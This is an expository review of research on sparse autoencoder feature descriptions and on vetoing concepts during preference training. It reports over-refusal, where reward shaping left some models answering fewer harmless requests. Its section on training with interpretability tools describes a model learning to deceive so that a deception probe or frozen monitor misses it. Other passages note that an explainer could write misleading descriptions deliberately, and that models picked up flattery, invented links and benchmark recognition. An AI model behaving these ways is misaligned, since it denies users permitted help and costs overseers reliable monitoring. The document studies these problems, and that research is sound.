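Sometimes the description is reasonable, but the feature doesn't activate on everything it covers. A feature active on many harmful requests may still miss others of the same kind. Reading its activating examples won't reveal this, because the missed requests are not among them.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often a feature activates on text similar to its known activating examples. A language model saw 15 of these examples, without a description of the feature, and wrote ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those passages that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu tested features from a Gemma-2-2B sparse autoencoder that has about a million. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including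 23 at 0.2 or less.

About 6% of the features that looked clear missed at least half of the new passages. Most of them did well, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The new passages were fair tests. Human judges, who didn't know which passages were which, rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples.

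The 6% may be too low for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that need more than a short snippet of context, which removed nearly four-fifths of their original sample. This filtering would tend to remove features for traits that only show over a whole answer, such as padding.

Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. If it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use one fewer by activating only the algebra feature on a page of algebra. The mathematics feature then covers all of mathematics except algebra, but its activating examples don't show this exception.

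A related problem is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE uses several features to represent a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. Each of these features is more specific and harder to describe. When Puri and colleagues moved from an SAE with about 16,000 features to one with about 65,000, the clarity of Neuronpedia's descriptions fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Average sensitivity also falls with size, from 0.92 or more at 65,000 features to 0.87 or less at a million. A menu built from a larger SAE can offer finer choices, but its entries are likely to be less reliable.

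### Why the figures differ

SAE size probably explains part of the gap between the two audits, since Meng and colleagues' SAE was about 16 times larger. The samples also differ. Meng and colleagues noticed that good descriptions were more common among low-numbered features, which their SAE's training method prioritizes, and a random sample contains few of those. Parkhamchuk and Payne used an older SAE that was not trained that way, so its first 50 features may be fairly typical.

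The layer matters too, and the middle layers of a model seem to be the hardest to describe. Puri and colleagues found that average clarity for neurons was 0.44 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through, and 0.67 at layer 20. They examined 50 of the layer 12 neurons by hand and confirmed that many responded to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng found a similar pattern without using activating examples. They calculated which words each feature promotes and found a coherent set for about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models. The share was highest in the early and late layers and lowest in between. The quarter is somewhat arbitrary because they chose the cut-offs for "coherent" themselves, but the pattern across layers held when they changed the cut-offs. Meng and colleagues did their audit in the middle of a model, while Parkhamchuk and Payne worked at layer 20.

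The audits also used different criteria. Ten of the 19 failures in the milder audit concerned readability or effects on the output, neither of which Meng and colleagues assessed. Without these, the failure rate falls to 9 in 50, or 18%. The rate in the harsher audit, excluding the patternless features, was 22 in 45, or 49%. Both audits assessed whether the description fits the input, and on that criterion the gap is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 50 between the headline figures.

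A description that seems right to a casual reader can fail a strict test. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues had a language model turn some of their feature descriptions into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' real activity. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

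The language model that judged SAEVerbalizer counted two descriptions as agreeing even if one was much broader than the other. A stricter rule would lower SAEVerbalizer's agreement rates.

Finally, some models write much better descriptions than others. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often passages written from a feature's description activate that feature, using features from two layers in each of three models. The success rate was 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which the older GPT-4o mini wrote. It was usually higher for descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 19% to 56%. The best results, 27% to 58%, came from a model that He and colleagues had trained to prefer descriptions that pass this kind of test.

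Better explainers also give different features more distinct descriptions. Among pairs of clearly different features, the share with very similar descriptions fell from 16% with the default explainer to 7% with Claude and 4% with the specially trained model. Older audits may therefore overstate the errors a reviewer would face today. But a strong explainer can still be badly wrong. GPT-5 described one feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", when it was active on film titles containing the word "Hates".

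In a narrow field, descriptions can be good enough to act on. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text from described features. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, and checked whether the detector's output moved in the predicted direction. It did for 89% to 99% of features in academic peer reviews, depending on the version of the detector, and for 60% to 81% in more varied text. Many of the most useful features in the peer reviews were very simple, and so relatively easy to describe, such as the word "thorough" or a bracket at the start of a list.

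None of these studies sampled features the way a menu for preference data would. Such a menu shows the features that differ most between chosen and rejected answers, and these could be easier or harder to interpret than the average feature.

### How each error misleads a reviewer

A description that is too broad weakens a veto, as explained in the last section, but it may do more harm by leading the reviewer to accept a feature, because the broad category can sound harmless when the feature covers only its worst part. Suppose a feature is active on invented links but is described as "references and further reading". A reviewer would judge references in general, find them useful and accept the feature.

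When a description is too narrow, the reviewer underestimates the effects of the decision. For example, a feature for all kinds of flattery might be described as "compliments on the user's code". One reviewer might accept it as a harmless courtesy, while another might veto it as a minor irritation and end up with a model that never encourages anyone.

People probably accept features with plainly wrong descriptions more often than they veto them, because many of these descriptions name something dull. For example, the standard pipeline described one feature as responding to the preposition "on" when it responds to nouns related to television. Hardly anyone would veto a feature described as a preposition or a verb ending, whatever it actually responded to. Anyone who did would be vetoing a concept they had never considered.

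Confusing input with output is more dangerous, because it can lead a careful reviewer to confidently veto the wrong feature. For example, a feature might be active when users mention self-harm and make the model more likely to suggest calling a helpline. If the description says only "mentions of self-harm", a reviewer may well veto the feature to protect users, and the model will learn less of the behavior that protects them. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their output, and found that the automated methods consistently got these wrong.

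When a concept is split across several features, a reviewer is likely to stop too early. The reviewer vetoes "flattery", sees the entry disappear and considers the matter settled, while separate features for praising a user's writing or ideas remain on the menu or fall below its threshold. Absorption makes this harder to notice. The general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active, so a screen like that of Bhalla and colleagues, which groups features by shared activity, may put the two in different groups. The general entry would also understate how strongly the data favors the concept, since it misses every case where only the specific feature is active.

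An explainer could also write misleading descriptions deliberately, and these audits would not necessarily have caught it.

### Anthropic's view in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favors work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

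This judgment also covers tools that describe a model's activity as it works, such as the natural language autoencoders discussed earlier, but its distinction between a monitor and a primary defense applies to feature descriptions too. An engineer can investigate a monitor's false alarm and dismiss it, but a reviewer who has only the description has no second source to check it against, so a mistaken veto affects training directly.

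## What happens in training when a concept is vetoed

A veto has no effect until someone changes the training to carry it out. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, mostly on the Dolci preference data. The methods worked well on traits the researchers had planted in the data, but much less well on most of the odd habits found in the real data.

### The reward as a sum of concepts

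Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the size of the penalty for drifting. The best possible result is then

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 2.0 and 1.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the first ends up $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely as the second. If these were the only possible answers, the model would give the first answer 62% of the time.

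As explained earlier, Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of concept scores, and a veto removes one term. If $c_i(x,y)$ scores how far an answer expresses concept $i$, the formula becomes

$$\log \pi^*(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt.

The split into separate terms assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, meaning that knowing whether an answer has one of them doesn't help predict whether it has another. Real concepts often aren't independent. For example, an answer with bold headings is more likely than most to have a table, so a correction aimed at bold type may also affect tables.

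### Four ways to cancel a concept

Data filtering removes the examples in which the vetoed concept seems to explain the preference, or gives them less weight. It can drop whole pairs or only the words that express the concept. Dropping a pair also loses anything else the model could have learned from it.

Reward shaping keeps the data and subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

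Here $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, for example by the activity of an SAE feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the two answers above have emoji scores of 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 1, their rewards become 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. The second answer now has the higher reward, and the model gives the first answer only 45% of the time.

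This reversal is right only if emojis contributed that much to the original reward. A yes-or-no veto doesn't specify $\lambda$, and someone other than the reviewer will probably choose it. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the answer with more emojis would still win, 1.6 to 1.45. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model learns to avoid emojis, which is more than the reviewer asked for.

DPO never calculates the reward separately, so Bhalla and colleagues put the correction into the loss:

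$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

$\Delta$ is ordinary DPO's comparison between the chosen and rejected answers, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are their concept scores. If the chosen answer has more emojis, the added term is 0.7. At the start of training, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.40 and weakens the push towards the chosen answer by about a third. The emojis already account for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from it. If people picked the emoji answer in 62% of many such pairs, training would end with the same slight preference for the plainer answer as before.

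Steering during training looks backwards at first. The trainer adds the concept's direction $v$ to the model's activity $h$, with strength $m$:

$$h \leftarrow h + m\,v$$

This makes the model more likely to use emojis during training. Because the push already produces them, the model can match the chosen answers without learning to use emojis itself. The trainer then removes the push, which ideally removes the emojis too.

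Inoculation prompting does the same thing with words. During training, the trainer adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "Use emoji liberally throughout your response", and later leaves it out. The model can then learn to associate the emojis with the instruction, which makes it less likely to use them everywhere.

### Tests with planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the methods on traits they had added to the data: formality, forced cheerfulness, overconfidence, refusing to take a position, and working the word "goblin" into everything. They altered about 5% of the preference pairs and about 5% of the examples from the previous training stage. This was enough to make a model mention goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions.

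All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits, though the results varied by trait. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for the broad traits, which have no word like "goblin" to remove.

These were favorable conditions. The researchers knew which traits they had planted, so they could ask a language model for matching answers with and without each trait and build a direction from the difference between the two sets. As detectors, these directions scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A reviewer who picks a feature by its description has no such assurance that the feature captures the whole concept and nothing else.

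### What the forecasts predict

On the real Dolci data, vetoing a concept depends first on whether the menu identifies the right concepts. Its forecasts were better for the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) than for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). This is partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

Chosen answers may be longer than rejected ones, which would make almost any concept look favored. To avoid such false leads in their forecasts for the whole dataset, Bhalla and colleagues compared the pairs on each topic with all the other pairs. They also split the data in half and kept only the effects that went in the same direction in both halves.

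The R² of 0.9 compares two measures of feature activity, the forecast and the outcome, which could agree perfectly even if every description were wrong. GPT-5-mini wrote the on-screen summaries, and the researchers checked them by browsing examples. They measured the outcome on prompts from Dolci, the training data, so R² may be lower for prompts unlike those.

### Side effects on other habits

Most attempts to block one formatting habit also suppressed others. Bhalla and colleagues tested five habits: bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. They chose formatting because they expected it to violate the independence assumption and because a simple text search can count each habit.

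The side effects seem to come largely from the detectors, which are linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input). Probes trained to detect one habit behaved more like detectors of formatting in general, so filtering with them removed all kinds of formatting.

Single SAE features had smaller side effects but removed less of the habit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest feature splitting as the reason, since bold type in web text and in scientific documents may have separate features. A reviewer who vetoes a narrow entry may therefore miss half the habit, while vetoing a broad one may remove other habits too. Grouping the features, as the screen does, would make the veto more complete but probably less precise.

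A side effect can also have no obvious connection to the concept. Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping in reverse to make a model more playful, and its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell as they increased the strength. The loss was 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. On one set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 25.5% to 0.3%.

When the researchers instead amplified a "poetic" trait, they applied the correction only to about 6,400 pairs in which the chosen answer was creative writing. Average accuracy stayed within one point of the baseline, even at twice the highest strength used for playfulness. The traits differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a veto should apply only where the reviewer objects to the concept. For example, vetoing emojis only in medical answers may be safer than vetoing them everywhere.

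### Refusals of harmful requests

Ordinary DPO on Dolci made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire cites a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, where a rogue AI has to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The researchers could trace the problem to particular pairs because Ai2 publishes the individual answers and intermediate versions of its models.

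The table shows the best setting that Bhalla and colleagues found for two of the methods. Three of the models were trained on Dolci, and the 70B model on a similar dataset. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance over refusal.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
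| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

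Bhalla and colleagues consider reward shaping the best method here. It produced the fewest harmful responses in every model and kept roughly the same general accuracy as ordinary DPO. But three of the four models trained this way answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. Filtering reduced harmful responses less, but every filtered model answered more harmless requests than it had at the start. Which result is better depends on how much one minds a model refusing harmless requests, and a non-expert could reasonably help decide that.

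Reward shaping also did more than a veto would. Filtering can only remove things the model would have learned, so a veto on "complying with harmful requests" should leave the model roughly as cautious as it was before DPO. The researchers set the reward shaping strong enough to make the model much more cautious than that.

The other two methods did worse. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering needed a redesign before it worked reasonably well.

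Bhalla and colleagues built their own direction for refusal by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, so their experiment doesn't test choosing a feature from a list of automatically generated descriptions. Someone who vetoed an SAE feature described as "agreeing to risky requests" might get a very different result.

### Four narrow behaviors

The main argument for the screen is that it finds problems nobody would think to test for. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such problems, using 100 test prompts for each. Three are the invented links, the flattery about physics and the fan fiction about ponds described earlier. The fourth is the model's tendency to identify which benchmark, or standard AI test, a description refers to, which could make later test results less trustworthy.

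| Behavior | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best attempt to prevent it | Share of the increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Fan fiction (content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Flattery about physics (praise score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and it still left more than nine times as many as before DPO. It came from a plain text search that found web addresses in the chosen answers and removed 9,732 pairs. The search required no feature description and did not distinguish real links from invented ones. Reward shaping, which used a direction for the behavior, left between 399 and 429 invented links, depending on its strength.

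For the benchmark and fan fiction behaviors, the researchers also tried removing the cluster of prompts their tool had identified. This is about the closest the study comes to a reviewer vetoing an entry on the screen. Both behaviors became slightly more common than under ordinary DPO, at 28% and 3.91. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing the clusters helped.

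In the fan fiction case, the model had probably already learned to write these stories in the previous training stage. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar requests in that stage's data. Other creative writing in the preference data may then have strengthened this tendency. A reviewer who sees only the preference data can't veto what the model learned earlier, and the screen gives no warning of this.

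Flattery was difficult for a similar reason. The model already scored high on general tests of flattery before DPO, and the preference data had few clear examples outside physics. Stronger corrections brought flattery back to roughly its earlier level, but strengthening them further only reduced accuracy.

Goodfire acknowledges that its methods didn't fully fix the links or the flattery, and suggests rewriting the faulty examples instead. Bhalla and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the methods treat concepts as a flat list. For example, "flattery about physics" combines a topic with a manner, and the manner overlaps with politeness and legitimate agreement. They want future methods to organize concepts in a hierarchy, so that someone could reduce a model's deference to false claims but keep its politeness.

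### Who chose the concepts

Bhalla and colleagues present their screen as a way to collect detailed feedback from users, but they did not test it on any. They browsed the clusters and picked the targets themselves. They also decided how to turn each target into a filter or a direction, which took considerable skill. Their results therefore show what a veto can do when interpretability researchers choose it and carry it out, but not whether anyone else would find the same problems or recognize them as problems.

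In some systems, no person makes the choice. *SAFER* (2025) examines a reward model, which is a separate model that scores answers during training. It selects the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rates how relevant each feature is to safety, and only those with the top rating of 5 count as safety features. Rating relevance is easier than the judgment a reviewer has to make, because a feature can be highly relevant to safety whether it makes a model safer or more dangerous.

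A reviewer who vetoes a concept may also be overruling the people whose preferences went into the data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) also used SAEs to describe preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. If this holds generally, a reviewer might need to judge only a short list of features for each dataset.

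One of the datasets Movva and colleagues used came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. Its users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. When the researchers changed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. Relabeling is a stronger correction than filtering because it keeps the pair in the data and marks the other answer as preferred.

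The improvement came from overriding the voters' stated preferences. Few people would object when the content is toxic, but a reviewer could use the same tool to override voters on humor or bluntness, where the reviewer's opinion deserves no more weight than theirs. On another dataset, Movva and colleagues learned how much each person cared about each subjective feature, which improved their predictions of what people would prefer. A system that did this wouldn't need one reviewer to decide matters of taste for everybody.

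### Why deleting a direction can fail

The most obvious way to veto a concept is to delete its direction from each training update. In the toy model from the first section, the first number stood for arithmetic and the second for pirate speech. If a piece of text would change the model by (0.3, 0.2), this method would veto pirate speech by applying (0.3, 0) instead.

Deleting a direction from the update eventually fails, as Goodfire warns in its essay, because it doesn't change the reward. The formula for the best possible model still includes the term for pirate speech, so the best-scoring model still talks like a pirate. The deletion blocks only one route to that model. A real model has thousands of directions in each of many layers, and some other combination of them can produce the same speech.

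The four methods above avoid this by changing what the training rewards, or by supplying the concept from outside so the model doesn't have to learn it. They can still fail if the score for the concept is incomplete. For example, if the score covers "arr" and "matey" but not "ye", training can still teach the model to say "ye".

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also deletes a direction, but from the model's activity rather than from the update. In the toy model, an activity of (2, 1) would become (2, 0) during training. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as closely related to their own steering method. Steering adjusts how much a concept contributes to the reward, whereas ablation removes the model's representation of it. Bhalla and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such methods mostly used small, artificial datasets with planted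 correlations. Their own results show that success on planted traits may not carry over to real preference data.

### Descriptions that go out of date

An explainer describes a feature as it works in one version of a model, and training then changes the model. Goodfire's essay calls this perhaps the most challenging problem for its approach. Parts of the model may change meaning during training, leaving the tools for reading them outdated.

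*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed two families of models through five generations, each trained on the output of earlier ones. SAEs built for the original models fitted each new generation less well, especially in the deeper layers. Training the SAEs some more restored most of their ability to reconstruct the model's activity. However, classifiers that used only a few of the top features still did worse than before, while classifiers that used all the features did not.

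This matters for a menu because each entry is a single feature or a small group. An engineer could update the SAE, see a good reconstruction score and keep using the old descriptions, even though individual features had become less useful. The study included only one training run per model family, and it used one round of DPO, which may change a model differently from repeated training on the model's own output.

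Something similar happens in CLIP, a model that connects images with text. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary further training changed both the directions in the model's representation and how active they were. A penalty could keep the overall geometry almost identical, but the model still changed which features it used.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps an old SAE fixed so that any change in its output must come from the model. This is a sensible way to detect changes, but a feature's old description may no longer be reliable.

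The problem is smaller than it sounds within a single DPO run. The answers in the dataset don't change, and Bhalla and colleagues scored them all with a frozen copy of the model before training began in their refusal experiments. The direction therefore only had to be right for that copy. The risk arises when someone later uses the same descriptions to inspect the trained model or review the next dataset.

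### The dispute over training on interpretability

Some AI safety researchers think nobody should use interpretability tools in training. Suppose a probe detects deception in a model's activity, and training penalizes the model whenever the probe responds. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. Both would earn the same reward. In the second case, the developers would have lost their means of noticing the deception and would probably believe they had removed it.

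Goodfire agrees that naive versions have this problem, but argues in its essay that fairly simple changes can avoid it. In the company's work on hallucinations, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't escape the penalty by rearranging its own activity. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. However, a model could learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads.

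The essay also proposes using different tools for training and testing. SAEs take little enough compute to run constantly during training. Slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, could be reserved for a thorough check before release. Goodfire concedes that all such solutions are hypothetical for now, and that if every interpretability tool depends on the same principle, they may share the same blind spots.

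Critics of the essay argue that choosing among the parts of an update is safe only if people can identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise training pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. The error rates in the previous section show that current feature descriptions don't meet this condition.

The objection is strongest against methods that block one way of reaching a concept but leave the reward for it in place. If filtering removes every example that rewards flattery, training no longer pushes the model to find another way to flatter. In practice no filter catches every example, so training will still push the model toward the kinds of flattery that the filter missed.

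Bhalla and colleagues measured how well the direction for refusal still controlled each model after training. Steering on the chosen answers to strengthen refusals damaged the direction as an interpretability tool, which lost some of its effect even after they recalculated it for the trained model. Reward shaping, filtering and a version of steering applied to the rejected answers left the direction largely intact. However, these were single rounds of training, and a developer might apply vetoes over many rounds.

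Checks on a veto should therefore not rely on the feature used to carry it out. If a feature for flattery becomes less active after training, the model may flatter less, or it may flatter in ways that the feature doesn't detect. A text search is enough to check for emojis and tables. For flattery and overconfidence, Bhalla and colleagues used language models as judges, which are independent of the feature but can also make mistakes.

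## Experiments in which people corrected preferences a model had inferred

In the experiments on Dolci, researchers themselves chose which concepts to veto. Wojtowicz and colleagues gave a similar choice to members of the public, in what seems to be the closest test so far of lay people making this kind of decision. Nearly 600 people read machine-written statements about their own preferences and corrected the ones they disagreed with. Each person's corrections changed a small model that predicted their choices. The corrections made the model more accurate in three of the four groups, but all four groups thought the corrected model described them better.

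### Finding and naming the dimensions

The system describes preferences using ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. To find them, a language model reads 100 pairs of options and gives five reasons why someone might prefer each side, or 1,000 reasons in all. It merges these into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. For example, the low end of "privacy" is public exposure, and the high end is keeping personal matters private.

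The language model then compares options two at a time on each dimension. It makes every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and the system discards answers that change. A statistical model turns the remaining answers into a score for each option, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. An embedding model converts the text of each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the direction in those numbers that best fits the scores.

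This system starts with a name and searches for a direction to match it, whereas an explainer starts with a direction and describes it. The name is therefore always readable, but the direction may fit it badly. As a check, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each direction with a rougher estimate, the average of the highest-scoring options minus the average of the lowest-scoring ones. The agreement was 0.72 to 0.83 for dilemmas and 0.56 to 0.70 for films, where 1 means identical.

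The ten named dimensions cover only about 15% of the variation among options. The best possible ten directions would cover 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films, but they have no names. The named dimensions still predicted people's choices better than those directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

### What participants did

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one study on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants chose which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable", or which of two films they would rather watch right now.

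All participants began with five practice questions. In each, they saw one dimension, chose which of two options had more of it, and then learned whether their answer matched the system's scores. This probably helped them read the dimension names the way the system used them.

They then made 20 choices. About a third of the participants did nothing else. The others saw three statements after each choice, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". One group of them could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could change it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

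The system based each statement on a single choice. If the chosen film had far more action than the other one, the system would infer that the person loves action, even if they had picked the film for its jokes. This probably made many statements wrong, which gave participants real errors to correct.

### How a correction changes the model

The model learns a list of weights $\theta$ for each person, with one weight per dimension. It gives the person's choice a probability of $\sigma(\theta \cdot u)$, where $u$ lists how much more of each dimension the chosen option has than the rejected one. As in DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

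The corrections become a prior, $\bar\theta$, which is a set of weights that the model is pulled towards. Each statement has a value, positive for "love" and negative for "aren't into", for example. The system averages the values of all the statements it showed about a dimension, counting each removed statement as zero. It then rescales these averages so that their overall size matches that of the weights learned from the choices alone. The final weights minimize

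$$-\sum_t \log \sigma(\theta \cdot u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the corrections with strength $\mu$.

Suppose someone has made one choice, and the chosen film had one unit more action and one unit more humor than the alternative. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and no corrections, the model gives each feature a weight of 0.52, because the choice doesn't show which one mattered. The person then removes "You love action intensity" and affirms "You love humor intensity". If each statement has a value of 1, the averages are 0 for action and 1 for humor. The original weights have an overall size of $\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.52^2} = 0.74$, so the prior becomes 0 for action and 0.74 for humor. With $\mu$ at 1, the new weights are 0.20 for action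 and 0.69 for humor.

Suppose the person now has to choose between two new films, one with a unit more action and the other with a unit more humor. The correction lowers the model's estimate of the action film's chance of being chosen from 50% to 38%. Action keeps some weight because the original choice still counts as evidence for it.

Removing a statement works much like a veto because it pulls one term in a sum towards zero, so it can't express dislike. Someone who hates action films and removes "You love action intensity" is treated as indifferent to action. The five-level version lets them choose "prefer to skip". In both versions, as with reward shaping, someone other than the person making the correction decides how strongly it counts.

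### Gains in accuracy

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by leaving out each choice in turn, fitting the model to the other 19 and checking whether it predicted the missing one. Among people who only made choices, the named dimensions were more accurate than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The table shows how adding corrections to the named dimensions changed the results. The last two columns are differences on six-point scales, and positive numbers favor the corrected model.

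| Study and type of correction | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, original settings | Preference for its summary | Higher rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
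| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

One choice in 20 is 5 percentage points, so the largest gain is roughly one more correct prediction per person. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. With a dataset as large as Dolci, a lack of data is rarely the reason for a veto, and more data of the same kind would not remove an unwanted trait.

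A finer control did not always produce better corrections. Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated participants who knew their own preferences and made occasional slips. On dilemmas, the simulation predicted a larger gain from five levels (5.7 points) than from affirming or removing (3.7 points), but with real people, affirming or removing produced the larger gain. The groups contained different people, so chance may explain some of this reversal. Real people may also be worse than simulated ones at saying how much they value something.

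### Approval without accuracy

After making their choices, participants in the correction groups saw two summaries of their preferences in random order, one from the corrected model and one from the uncorrected model, and judged which was more accurate. People who had affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, and their margin of preference was more than twice the margin for dilemmas. However, their corrections had not made the model better at predicting their choices.

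The mismatch is wider than this main result suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the tuned settings in the table after the experiment, using data from other participants. The summaries came from the original settings, which they had fixed in advance. Those settings mostly moved the model further towards the corrections, and they significantly improved accuracy in only one of the four groups, the one with the weakest preference for the corrected summary.

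One likely explanation is that the corrected summary repeats what people have just told the system. Someone who has removed "You love action intensity" three times will see action ranked lower and recognize their own edits, so the summary will feel right whether or not it predicts anything.

Approval still has some value, because a person's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want. Someone who picks an action film tonight may wish they watched fewer of them. Participants also gave higher ratings to the corrected model's predictions about further pairs, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But they saw the prediction before giving their own view, so they may have gone along with it.

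When people review a model's training, their approval is reasonable evidence about questions of value but poor evidence that a veto worked. Reviewers may well say they are happy with the result even if the model has hardly changed, so the developer also needs to measure the model's behavior.

### Differences from a review of training data

Participants were judging their own tastes, while a reviewer of training data judges a model's features.

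Wojtowicz and colleagues did not plant any false statements, so we can't tell from their results how often people would catch one. Participants also could not have noticed when a direction did not match its name. For example, if the direction named "emotional depth" really tracked period dramas, someone who truthfully affirmed "You love emotional depth" would have taught the model to predict that they would choose period dramas.

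The model also had only ten weights, and a mistaken correction affected predictions for only one person. It had no arithmetic ability or general knowledge that a correction could damage, so the experiment could not have shown the kind of side effects that Bhalla and colleagues found in language models.

Finally, a language model designed the dimensions to be readable and to matter to people's choices, whereas a menu of SAE features has to describe whatever the SAE found. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to answers written by language models, the case closest to preference data, but did not test that version on people. The method did worst on these answers. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and practicality, covered only 6% of the variation and overlapped much more than the dimensions for films or dilemmas.

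### Wrong descriptions of people's own tastes

A study of music listeners did deliberately include wrong descriptions. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), Sguerra, Epure and colleagues asked 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer to each rate 17 short profiles of musical taste. Language models had written 12 of them from the participant's own listening and five from other people's. Participants generally rated their own profiles higher.

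However, a stranger's whole profile is fairly easy to reject. The errors participants described in their comments were smaller, such as invented track names and artists assigned to the wrong genre. Even a description of someone's own taste can contain facts they can't check. One participant couldn't judge some profiles because they mentioned the artists' countries of origin, which the participant didn't always know.

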